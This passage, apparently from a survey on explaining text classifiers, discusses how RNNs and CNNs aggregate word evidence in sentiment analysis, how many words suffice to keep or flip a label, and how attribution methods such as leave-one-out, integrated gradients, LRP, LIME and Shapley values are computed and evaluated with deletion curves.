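Trained networks seem to learn roughly this. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler recurrent networks on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and single sentences about films. A recurrent network's *state* is the list of numbers it carries from word to word. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the state could vary in hundreds of directions, but two or three accounted for about 90% of its variation.

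They then looked for *fixed points*, states that hardly change when the network receives an input of zeros. These points lay along a line, with a strongly negative prediction at one end and a strongly positive one at the other. Words such as *amazing* pushed the state towards the positive end and words such as *horrible* towards the negative end, while neutral words barely moved it. This is called a *line attractor* because a state pushed off the line drifts back to it, then stays at whatever point it reaches.

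Near the line, the effects of the words simply add up. If $v(x_t)$ is the push from word $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text, the final score is roughly

$$b+\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-(T-t)/\tau}\,v(x_t).$$

The number $\tau$ sets how fast a push fades, and $b$ is the score with no words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured a $\tau$ of about 1,000 words for the slowest-fading direction and about 100 for the next two. After 175 more words, the average length of a Yelp review, 84% of a push remains in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two.

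The sum approximates the LSTM. Its error was around 10% for a single word and built up over a document, so the approximated LSTM classified much worse than the real one. But a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, which suggests that the task mostly requires adding up the words' contributions.

The same mechanism appears with more than two labels. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) found that with three news topics, the state moves inside a triangle with one corner per topic. The word *football* pushes the state strongly towards the sports corner, while most words hardly move it. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) builds on this account for networks that identify the purpose of a user's request.

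The line attractor also helps explain why an LSTM still gives sensible answers when most of a review is masked. Chen and colleagues masked words with zeros, and the state stays where it is when the input is zero. Carter and colleagues used the average embedding instead, which was almost identical to zeros in the networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. A long run of masked words should therefore leave the total nearly unchanged until the next visible word. Chen and colleagues' network stacked two LSTMs, so this explanation may fit it less exactly.

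### When a few words dominate the total

Even with a running total, whether a few words are enough depends on how unequal the pushes are. Suppose a 231-word review contains only praise, the network scores a blank text at −2, and the words' pushes add up to +8. The full review then scores 6. The table compares three ways of dividing those 8 points among the words, ignoring any fading.

| Push of the $k$-th strongest word | Strongest push | Share of the total in ten words | Score with ten words | Words needed to keep the label |
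|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every word | 0.03 | 4% | −1.7 | 58 |
| Proportional to $1/k$ | 1.33 | 49% | +1.9 | 3 |
| Proportional to $1/k^2$ | 4.88 | 94% | +5.6 | 1 |

When the pushes are equal, ten words move the score so little that the label changes to negative, and restoring the original label takes a quarter of the review. When the pushes are proportional to $1/k$, three words are enough to keep the label, but ten words recover only half of the total push. In the last row, ten words nearly reproduce the full score.

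The available evidence suggests that words differ greatly in how much they affect the prediction. In Carter and colleagues' aroma model, masking a word inside a sufficient set had a median effect about 700 times as large as masking a word outside one. The comparison by Maheswaranathan and colleagues is less informative. They sorted words into positive, negative and neutral by their weights in a simple linear classifier, so they expected a gap between the groups from the start, and the gap doesn't show how many words of an ordinary review fall in between.

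### Negation and word order

A pure running total would treat "not bad" as two negative words and, apart from slight fading, give the same score to any reordering of a review. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, tested this by shuffling the words of Yelp reviews. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to near the level of a classifier that ignores order. So at least 4% of the reviews changed label, and for the large majority word order made no difference.

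They then worked out how their best network, a GRU, handles context. Words such as *not* and *extremely* push the state off the line instead of along it, which changes the effect of the next words. After *extremely*, positive and negative words both push harder. After *not*, positive words push less or in the negative direction, and negative words push less or in the positive direction. The effect ends when the state returns to the line, within five to ten words.

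To check that the sideways movement causes the effect, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed it from the state after every word. The network still added up praise and complaints but no longer responded to *not* or *extremely*, and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions instead made almost no difference.

They also added the mechanism to a simple classifier that gives each word one weight:

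| Classifier | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| One weight per word | 93.57% |
| The same, with 400 context words that strengthen or weaken what follows | 94.76% |
| The same, with separate weights for words in context | 95.40% |
| The same, with extra weight for the start and end of a review | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The fourth classifier adds only short-range context and position to a sum of word weights, and it recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage. Context helped less on IMDB, where the classifier with one weight per word scored 89.5%, the fourth classifier 90.8% and an LSTM 91.6%. In the 2019 experiments, the classifier with one weight per word even beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB.

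A CNN handles negation inside its windows. Jacovi and colleagues report that one praise filter has a response of 9.5 to "is extremely useful", of which *extremely* contributes 3.2. When *not* replaces *extremely*, that word's contribution is −3.4 and the response drops to 2.9, below the filter's threshold. The negated phrase no longer counts as praise, but it counts as a complaint only if another filter responds to it.

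A filter can't detect a *not* that lies outside its window. In the Yelp model, a filter for the positive label responded strongly to "go wrong", because reviewers mostly write that you *can't* go wrong with something. Three-word windows such as "go wrong when" leave out the *can't*, so a sentence about how things go wrong would presumably activate the same filter.

Short windows can also give *not* too much influence. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's sentiment model labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" negative. The word *not* was necessary for that label, which became positive without it. They attribute the error to the small training set of 2,250 sentences.

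Negation should make sufficient sets slightly larger for both CNNs and LSTMs. If *not* changes the effect of *good*, a set that contains *good* may also need *not*, but rarely a whole sentence. This fits the pair {not, bad} that Anchors returned for an LSTM.

The order of whole phrases should matter even less. Max-pooling doesn't record where a window was, so moving "is truly wonderful" to the start of the ten-word text would leave its two responses unchanged. Only the windows across the new joins could change the result. In the GRU, words at the start and end of a review count somewhat more, but this has a tiny effect on accuracy. Removing the extra emphasis at the start reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, or 0.17 percentage points, and removing the emphasis at the end reduced it by 20.

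### Repeated words

The two mechanisms differ most clearly in how they handle repetition. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes that max-pooling gives the same output whether a feature occurs once or several times. A second "is truly wonderful" in the ten-word text would leave all three pooled values unchanged, but it would raise the score again in a running total.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, proved that an idealised CNN with very large weights can't distinguish a text with exactly one *b* from a text with two *b*s that are far apart. An LSTM's memory can count them, because each step can add 1 to a number with no upper limit.

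Merrill also trained recurrent networks on strings made of a run of *a*s, an equally long run of *b*s and a final *c*. The runs had up to 1,000 letters in training and at least 2,000 in the test. LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks were all almost perfectly accurate. When Merrill added random noise to their memories, the LSTM stayed at 99.9% accuracy, while the other two fell to about 50%.

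This shows that an LSTM can count reliably, but one trained on film reviews may not. Pasting the same sentence of praise into a review several times would test this directly. The LSTM's score should keep rising with each copy, while the CNN's should change at most once, apart from effects where the pasted text meets the text around it. If so, a few words should come closer to reproducing a CNN's full confidence than an LSTM's, because repeated praise adds nothing to the CNN's score after the first instance. In an LSTM, many mild remarks can together raise the score more than a single strong one.

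### Long documents

Adding neutral text can't lower a CNN's pooled values, although it gives each filter more chances to respond strongly by accident. In a recurrent network, the influence of earlier words fades as more text follows. With a $\tau$ of 1,000 words, a few hundred neutral words should still do little harm.

Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, tested this with bidirectional LSTMs, which combine one LSTM that runs forwards through the text with one that runs backwards. They trained the networks on 10,000 IMDB reviews, each with enough random Wikipedia sentences added to make up two thirds of the text. The ordinary network used only the final state in each direction. Another version max-pooled the states at all positions, much as a CNN does with its windows.

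| Network | Review alone | Review at the end, Wikipedia before it | Review in the middle, Wikipedia on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bidirectional LSTM | 86.6% | 85.9% | 50.3% |
| With averaging over all positions | 87.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| With max-pooling | 87.8% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

With Wikipedia text on both sides of the review, the ordinary network did no better than guessing, while the max-pooled network scored less than two points below its result on the review alone. The max-pooled network is still an LSTM, so this result supports the prediction about max-pooling but does not test a CNN directly.

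The 50.3% may be consistent with a memory of 1,000 words, because a network has to learn such a memory. Maini and colleagues found that the learning signal reaching the middle of a text was extremely weak early in training. With little data, the network could fit its training examples using the first and last few words before it had learned to carry information over longer distances. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, by contrast, had 500,000 Yelp reviews and analysed only their best networks.

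Even without added text, position can affect which words decide the prediction. Maini and colleagues replaced five neighbouring words at a time in texts of 400 to 500 words that the networks classified by topic. The ordinary LSTM's confidence depended mainly on words near the two ends, while the pooled networks' confidence did not. A small sufficient set for an ordinary LSTM may therefore consist of words near the start or end, even if the middle of the document contains stronger evidence.

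## Is the evidence concentrated in a few words or repeated throughout the text?

When ten words reproduce a review's label, the rest of the review may contain nothing useful, or it may contain dozens of other words that would have worked just as well. Post-hoc accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, but we can distinguish them by deleting the ten words and running the classifier on the rest.

Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, subtracts 1.25 and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. One positive review has a single word of praise, *masterpiece*, with a weight of 10, and otherwise only neutral words. Another has twenty different words of praise, each with a weight of 0.5. Each review scores 8.75, so the classifier's confidence is the same for both.

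One word is enough to keep the label of the *masterpiece* review, and any three are enough for the effusive review (1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25). The two reviews are similar by that measure but differ when those words are deleted. Deleting *masterpiece* leaves a score of −1.25, which flips the label, while deleting three words from the effusive review only lowers its score to 7.25. Its label flips only when 18 of the twenty words are gone. The SIS procedure would find six separate sufficient sets in the effusive review and one in the *masterpiece* review.

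For a text without complaints, let $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$ be the word weights, $W$ their sum and $c$ the amount the classifier subtracts. The smallest sufficient set consists of the $k$ heaviest words and the smallest flipping set of the $m$ heaviest, where $k$ and $m$ are the smallest numbers with

$$w_1+\dots+w_k>c,\qquad w_1+\dots+w_m\ \ge\ W-c .$$

Both sets start with the same words and differ only in the total weight they need. Keeping the label requires words worth more than 1.25 points, while flipping it requires deleting words worth the full score of 8.75. Flipping a confident prediction therefore takes many deletions, unless one or two words supply most of the score.

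### Four combinations

Two more reviews complete the picture, one with twenty very faint words of praise and one with a hundred slightly stronger ones.

| Words of praise | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest flipping set | What the combination indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word of weight 10 | Small (1) | Small (1) | Concentrated evidence with no substitute elsewhere in the text |
| 20 words of weight 0.5 | Small (3) | Large (18) | Redundancy: many small groups of words are each enough |
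| 20 words of weight 0.07 | Large (18) | Small (3) | Thinly spread evidence that is barely enough, so nearly every word is needed |
| 100 words of weight 0.1 | Large (13) | Large (88) | Thinly spread but plentiful evidence, in which no few words matter much |

The top row is harder to interpret when a review also contains complaints. The mixed review from earlier has 14 favourable words, which each add one point, and 12 unfavourable words, which each remove one. If the classifier subtracts no fixed amount from the total, the score is 2. One favourable word on its own is enough for a positive label, and deleting two favourable words flips the label by lowering the score to zero. Both sets are small, even though 26 words affect the decision. The flipping set is small because the score was close to zero, so its size means little without the original score.

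If a classifier labels a blank text negative by default, deleting words from an entirely negative review will never make it positive. Martens and Provost therefore looked mainly at documents that had received a label other than the default. They also found sets of words whose deletion changed the label for 46 adult web pages that their classifier had wrongly labelled non-adult, but those pages contained adult words that other words had outweighed.

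### How many deletions change the label

Martens and Provost used support vector machines (SVMs) to classify 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. A linear SVM adds up word weights like the classifier above, while an SVM with an RBF kernel lets a word's effect depend on the other words. The search first deletes the word whose removal lowers the score most, then keeps deleting words until the label changes. For a linear classifier, this always finds a smallest flipping set. The RBF version has no such guarantee, but a further search that swapped words in and out shortened fewer than 1% of the sets, each by one word.

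By deleting at most 30 words per page, the search changed the label of 84% of the pages that the linear SVM had classified as adult, deleting 15.1 words on average. For the RBF SVM, it changed the label of 82%, deleting 11.1 words on average. These averages exclude pages that needed more than 30 deletions, so they understate how many a typical page needs.

The evidence was much more concentrated on some pages than on others. One page started with a score of 0.89 and flipped after four deletions (*searches*, *nude*, *domain* and *adult*), an average of 0.23 points per word. Another started at 0.23 but took seven deletions, at about 0.03 points each. Martens and Provost describe a page with so many weak words that it took about 40 deletions, and one with so many strong words that it took at least 15. Pages that the linear SVM had wrongly labelled adult flipped after 9.2 deletions on average,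 compared with 15.3 for pages it had correctly labelled adult, probably because many of the wrongly labelled pages scored close to the cutoff.

The search usually found more than one flipping set per page, about 25 on average for the linear SVM. Martens and Provost take this as a sign of "substantial redundancy" in the evidence, but the count is a poor measure of redundancy. In the table above, the review with twenty faint words has 1,140 smallest flipping sets, because deleting any three of the words flips the prediction. The effusive review is far more redundant but has only 190. Many of the sets for a web page also differ by a single word. Three sets for one page share six words, including *hardcore* and *bondage*, and differ only in whether the seventh is *ac*, *access* or *all*. The number of deletions needed is better evidence of redundancy, and 15 words per page suggests that most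 pages had more evidence than the prediction required.

News posts needed far fewer deletions. Martens and Provost trained classifiers to recognise seven broad topics in the 20 Newsgroups collection, such as computers or recreation. Depending on the topic, the linear SVMs' labels changed after an average of 1.8 to 3.1 deletions, and the RBF SVMs' labels after 1.8 to 3.3. These averages cover only the posts whose labels changed within ten deletions, which made up between 82% and 98% of the posts.

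*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) repeated the test for one narrower topic, atheism, and added a comparison with random deletions. The posts had about 68 distinct words, not counting common ones such as *the*. A linear SVM's label changed after a median of two well-chosen deletions or 11 random ones. For an RBF version, the medians were one and eight. The random procedure skipped words whose deletion did not lower the score, so neutral words alone don't explain the gap. The words supporting the label also differed greatly in strength. In the effusive review, they are all equally strong, so well-chosen deletions would change the label no sooner than random ones.

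Random deletion can also reveal redundancy without a search. If each word is deleted with probability one half, the *masterpiece* review loses its label half the time. The effusive review loses its label only if at most two of its twenty words of praise survive, which happens about once in 5,000 tries. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports such a test on single sentences from film reviews. Deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy from 87.8% to 84.3%, and deleting about half the words lowered it to 71.4%.

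If every sentence depended on exactly one word, and the classifier guessed whenever that word was missing, accuracy would fall to about 69%. The measured 71.4% is close to this, so single sentences seem to contain little redundancy. Deleting half the words can also break up phrases such as "not bad", which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Reviewers have much more room to repeat their verdict in a full review, and the same test on full IMDB reviews would show how often they do.

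### Erasing words from hotel reviews

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for flipping sets in neural classifiers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Here the program goes through a review and decides for each word whether to delete it. If $D$ is the set of deleted words, and $z_t$ is 1 when the program deletes word $t$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

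$$R=\frac{1}{|D|}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the label changes}]-\gamma\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}| .$$

The first term is zero if the label stays the same and otherwise shrinks with every extra deletion. The second term penalizes switches within each sentence, with strength $\gamma$, and is similar to the penalty Lei and colleagues used.

This reward strongly favours very small sets but barely distinguishes between larger ones. Deleting one word instead of two raises the first term by 0.5, while deleting ten instead of eleven raises it by only 0.009. The switch penalty also favours deleting whole phrases. For both reasons, the method may find sets that are larger than necessary.

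Li and colleagues collected about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words. Reviewers had rated each hotel from 1 to 5 on several aspects, and the study used the ratings for value, rooms, service and location. For each aspect, they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from those of the other aspects, so that the classifiers could not infer the rating from general praise. The classifiers were a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which weights words and sentences by their relevance.

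Flipping the LSTM's ratings took more deletions than flipping the memory network's, and the deletions sometimes included passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better model. They illustrate this with four reviews and don't report the average number of words deleted, so the result can't be compared with the 15 words for web pages. The classifiers were also weak. The LSTM chose the right one of five ratings for only 30% to 51% of reviews, depending on the aspect. Even a change from four stars to three counts as a flip, though it is much smaller than a change from praise to complaint.

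They also deleted single words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. For *wonderful*, the average change was 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. The better networks seem to concentrate more on sentiment words, but a relative measure exaggerates the difference. A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 counts as a change of about 9.5, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 counts as only 0.43. Part of the gap may exist because the bidirectional LSTM was more confident to begin with.

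### What opinionated sentences leave behind

The results of deletion experiments depend on the classifier being tested. To learn about the reviews themselves, one can train classifiers on different parts of the text and compare their accuracy. *A Sentimental Education* (Pang and Lee, 2004) did this with 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, with an average length of 32 sentences. Pang and Lee first trained a detector to separate opinion from description, using 5,000 snippets from reviews and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. It classified 92% of such sentences correctly. They then discarded every sentence it labelled as description.

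The remaining extracts held about 60% of the words. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence, accuracy rose from 82.8% on full reviews to 86.4% on the extracts. With an SVM, it fell from 87.15% to 86.4%, a statistically insignificant drop. The discarded sentences had probably misled naive Bayes. Pang and Lee give the example "The protagonist tries to protect her good name", where *good* has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

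Naive Bayes was also nearly as accurate on just the five most opinionated sentences of each review, about 22% of the words, as on the full text. That is far more than ten words, but the selection is much fairer, because the detector learned only to tell opinion from description and could not select sentences for being positive or negative.

From the discarded sentences alone, naive Bayes still classified 71% of the reviews correctly, and the SVM 67%. Naive Bayes kept nearly two thirds of the advantage over guessing that it had with full reviews, and the SVM kept a little under half. Some of the discarded sentences must have contained opinions that the detector missed. Others may have described a plot or cast that is more common in good films than in bad ones. Either way, the evidence extends well beyond the sentences that most obviously express an opinion.

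### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They assigned two workers to each review, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to 8 stars. Others left the praise in place but undermined it, for instance by writing that a world is "supposed to be fantastic".

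The two workers often changed different parts of the same review. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for those of more than 300. If a single word conveyed the verdict, both workers would have had to address it, so the low overlap in long reviews suggests that the verdict appears in several places. But a worker can also counter a word by adding something elsewhere, and a long review offers more places to do so. The overlap therefore reflects both repetition of the verdict and differences in how people rewrite.

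*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) measured how much of an IMDB review has to change to flip a classifier's prediction. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a transformer that classified 95.9% of test reviews correctly. MiCE masks the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, has a language model fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label, and searches for the smallest share of masked text that flips the prediction. It flipped the prediction for all 5,000 reviews tested and changed 17.3% of the words on average, or around 40 words in a review of about 230 tokens.

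People needed about as many changes as MiCE. On 76 reviews from another collection, human edits that also flipped RoBERTa's prediction changed 14.9% of the words, compared with 17.9% for MiCE. MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that people changed, so quite different edits can flip the prediction for the same review.

Forty words is far more than the ten that are enough to keep a label, as we would expect if reviews are redundant. But the two numbers come from different classifiers and measure different things. Replacing praise with a complaint shifts the prediction more than deleting the praise does. In the effusive review, changing nine words from +0.5 to −0.5 flips the label, while deletion takes 18 words. Flipping RoBERTa's predictions by deletion alone might therefore take even more than 40 words. However, MiCE adjusts the amount of masked text in coarse steps, and Ross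 and colleagues acknowledge that its edits aren't strictly minimal.

Reviews also vary widely around this average. A version of MiCE that made slightly larger edits on average flipped the predictions for 902 of the 5,000 reviews by changing at most 5% of their words, or about 11 words in a typical review. Many of these edits changed a numerical rating. In one example, MiCE replaced "7/10" with "4/10" at the end of a review full of praise, and RoBERTa's prediction became negative.

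Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. The example shows that "4/10" can outweigh a great deal of praise, but not that the original label depended on "7/10". If someone deleted the rating instead of replacing it, the praise might still be enough for a positive label. Adding strong new evidence can flip the label even when the original evidence is repeated throughout the review.

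### When readers and classifiers use different evidence

Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original reviews and tested them on the edited ones. The table shows the results for training on about 1,700 reviews.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

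An edited review has the opposite label from the original, so a classifier that was right about the original must change its prediction to be right about the edited version. The LSTM's two figures imply that it kept its old prediction on at least 30% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. For BERT, the figure could be as low as 6%. In the reviews where the LSTM kept its prediction, the workers' edits reversed the sentiment for a reader but left enough evidence for the LSTM to keep predicting the old label.

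The linear models counted words such as *romantic* and *lives* as positive and words such as *horror* and *minutes* as negative. These words don't tell a reader whether a review is positive or negative, so the workers had no reason to change them. Because a classifier also counts words that merely tend to appear in positive or negative reviews, its flipping set can be larger than a person would expect. The LSTM's accuracy on the edited reviews rose to 68.0% when it was trained on 19,000 reviews, so it probably relied less on such words with more training examples.

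However, these words were not strong evidence by themselves. When Kaushik and colleagues cut the edited passages out of the training reviews, classifiers trained on the remaining text did much worse on complete original reviews. The SVM got 57.8% right and the LSTM 60.2%, while BERT did no better than chance. So the edited passages contained most of what the classifiers could learn about sentiment.

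This need not conflict with the 71% that Pang and Lee obtained from discarded sentences. The workers could change a single phrase of opinion inside a plot description, while Pang and Lee's detector had to keep or discard whole sentences. The workers also had to leave a coherent review with the opposite verdict, which meant dealing with every clear opinion. Their edits are therefore closer to covering all the openly evaluative passages than to the smallest set of changes that would flip a classifier's prediction.

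### Where reviewers put the verdict

Much of a film review gives no verdict. *CORE* (2022), which generates edited reviews automatically, notes that several sentences in a typical IMDB review only describe things such as the plot or the cast. It also notes that people reversed the verdicts of long reviews by editing a few sentences.

Pang and Lee found that the last sentences of a review gave clearly better accuracy than the same number of first sentences. They suggest that reviewers usually start with the plot and finish with their opinion. The most opinionated sentences generally did better than either, so some of the best evidence must lie elsewhere in the review.

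Becker and Aharonson (2010), in *Last but Definitely not Least*, tested the same idea on people. They took 16 Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, each at least five sentences long, and asked readers to guess the reviewer's star rating. One group of 35 people read the full reviews, and another group of 36 saw only single sentences from them. A correlation of 1 between the guesses and the reviewers' ratings would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing.

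| What readers saw | Correlation with the author's rating |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.79 |
| Last sentence only | 0.76 |
| Second sentence only | 0.47 |

The last sentence was almost as informative as the whole review, though 16 reviews are too few to rely much on the exact figures. The second sentence represented everything between the first and the last, so a sentence from the middle might have been more informative.

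Becker and Aharonson argue that reviewers use the last sentence to restate their main point. If they are right, a last sentence that is enough by itself to convey the verdict is a sign of redundancy, because the verdict also appears earlier in the review. Neither study tested this directly by deleting only the last sentence and checking whether readers or classifiers still reached the same verdict.

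## Which methods find the deciding words, and how are they scored?

The simplest attribution method scores each word by deleting it and measuring how much the prediction changes. This can understate a word's importance when a review repeats its verdict, because deleting one word of praise may barely change the prediction. Other methods handle repetition better, but they require anywhere from a single run of the classifier to more runs than any computer could finish.

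### How each method scores a word

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for the label it predicted, and $e_i$ the embedding of word $i$. *Leave-one-out* masks each word in turn and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A 231-word review takes 232 runs, one for the full text and one for each word.

*Gradient times input* is much cheaper. It multiplies each word's gradient, the output's response to a tiny change in the word's embedding, by the embedding itself:

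$$\phi_i=e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}f(x).$$

One forward and one backward pass produce all 231 scores. If the output were linear in each word's embedding, these scores would equal the leave-one-out scores obtained by replacing one embedding at a time with zeros. But the output often flattens once a review is clearly positive. A small change to any word then makes almost no difference, so every gradient is close to zero.

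*Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral text $b$ to the review:

$$\phi_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_i}f\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).$$

Each of the $m$ steps takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the review is. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used 50 steps, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tried 100 and 1,000.

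*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. If unit $j$ adds up the inputs $a_iw_{ij}$ to get $z_j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j},$$

with a tiny constant added to keep the denominator away from zero. The rule suits networks that add, but the gates of an LSTM multiply. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to such networks, and Poerner and colleagues adopted their solution, which treats the gates as fixed weights. Suppose one entry of the memory is 3, of which 2 comes from earlier words and 1 is new content from the current word. The current word then gets a third of the relevance and the earlier words share the rest. The gates get nothing, so a word that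 acts mainly by opening or closing them may receive too little credit. LRP costs about as much as gradient times input. A close relative, DeepLIFT, divides up the *difference* between the output and the output for a neutral text. It can therefore pass importance back even where the gradient is zero, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out.

LIME, which fits one weight $v_i$ per word to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden copies of the review, minimises

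$$\sum_n \pi_n\Big(f(z_n)-v_0-\sum_i v_i z_{ni}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $z_{ni}$ is 1 if word $i$ is visible in copy $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_n$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The number of copies ranges from 100, the smallest setting Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tried, to 5,000 in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019). With 100 copies of a 231-word review, LIME has to estimate more weights than it has outputs to fit.

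*Shapley values* come from game theory. Imagine revealing the words of a blank review one by one in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average rise in the output when that word appears:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\right].$$

The exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of visible words. A 231-word review has $2^{231}$ such sets, or about $3\times10^{69}$, so in practice researchers use a sample. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) uses 100 samples and reports that this takes 200 times as much computation as its own word scores, which need about one run per word. For 231 words, that comes to about 46,200 runs.

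### Two words that can replace each other

If a network scores the text "superb, wonderful" by counting the visible words and capping the total at 1, its output is $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$. Either word alone gives the full output of 1, and a blank text gives 0.

| Method | Score of each word | Cost on a 231-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 232 runs |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
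| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 50 to 1,000 forward and backward passes |
| LRP | 0.5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| LIME | 0.5 | 100 to 5,000 runs |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | $3\times10^{69}$ runs, or 46,200 with sampling |

Leave-one-out scores each word at zero because the other word keeps the output at 1. Masking both takes the output to 0, so together they account for all of it. The gradient is zero because the total is already above the cap. Integrated gradients also covers the first half of the path, where the total is still below 1 and each word has a gradient of 1. For Shapley values, *superb* raises the output by 1 if it is added before the other word and by nothing if it is added after.

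A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. If the network output 1 only when *both* words were visible, as with *not* and *bad*, their Shapley values would again be 0.5 each, and so would their LIME weights if every combination of visible words were equally common. Neither method can then distinguish two words that are each sufficient from two that have an effect only together. Leave-one-out can, because it scores each word 1 when both are needed and 0 when either is sufficient.

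Chen, Zheng and Ji reverse leave-one-out by giving the classifier one word at a time and scoring each word by the output. This immediately finds interchangeable words but misses pairs like *not* and *bad*, whose effect depends on the combination.

Max-pooling makes a CNN behave somewhat like the capped network, because a filter uses its second-best window when the best one is removed. A linear classifier avoids this problem if we measure its score before converting it to a probability, because leaving out a word then lowers the score by exactly that word's weight, however much other praise the review contains.

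### Deletion curves

Without a known right answer, the usual way to judge a ranking of words is to delete words in that order and watch the output. The results form a *deletion curve*, which should drop steeply if the ranking put the important words first. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) condenses the curve into one number, the average fall over all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus r_1,\dots,r_i})\right],$$

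where $r_1,\dots,r_i$ are the first $i$ words to go. Deleting from the top of the ranking gives the *comprehensiveness score*, and higher is better. Deleting from the bottom gives the *sufficiency score*, for which lower is better, because the top-ranked words stay until the end and should hold up the output on their own.

Both scores are still used for language models, though not always in this form. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes them at five points, for the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME and Kernel SHAP. Chen, Zheng and Ji delete only the top 20% and average the fall over documents, but they also call the result AOPC, so AOPC values from different papers can measure different parts of the curve.

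The deletion test also favours some methods by design. Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most, so no ranking can beat it when only one word is deleted. Chen, Zheng and Ji noticed that this simple method outscored theirs when they deleted few words, and suspected that this was because it matched the metric.

### Four toy models

A more serious problem arises when researchers compare scores between classifiers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show it with two linear models that each read four inputs:

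$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.0x_1+0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4 .$$

With all four inputs present, both models output 1. The correct attribution is the list of weights, so the right ranking is known. The table shows how far the output falls as the inputs are removed in that order.

| Deletion order | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, heaviest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
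| $f_2$, heaviest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, lightest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, lightest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both perfect, but the one for $f_2$ scores better on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.90 against 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.35 against 0.50. It scores better only because $f_2$ puts most of its weight on one input, while $f_1$ spreads its weight over several.

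The way a model combines its inputs matters too. The next two models use the same weights but different logic:

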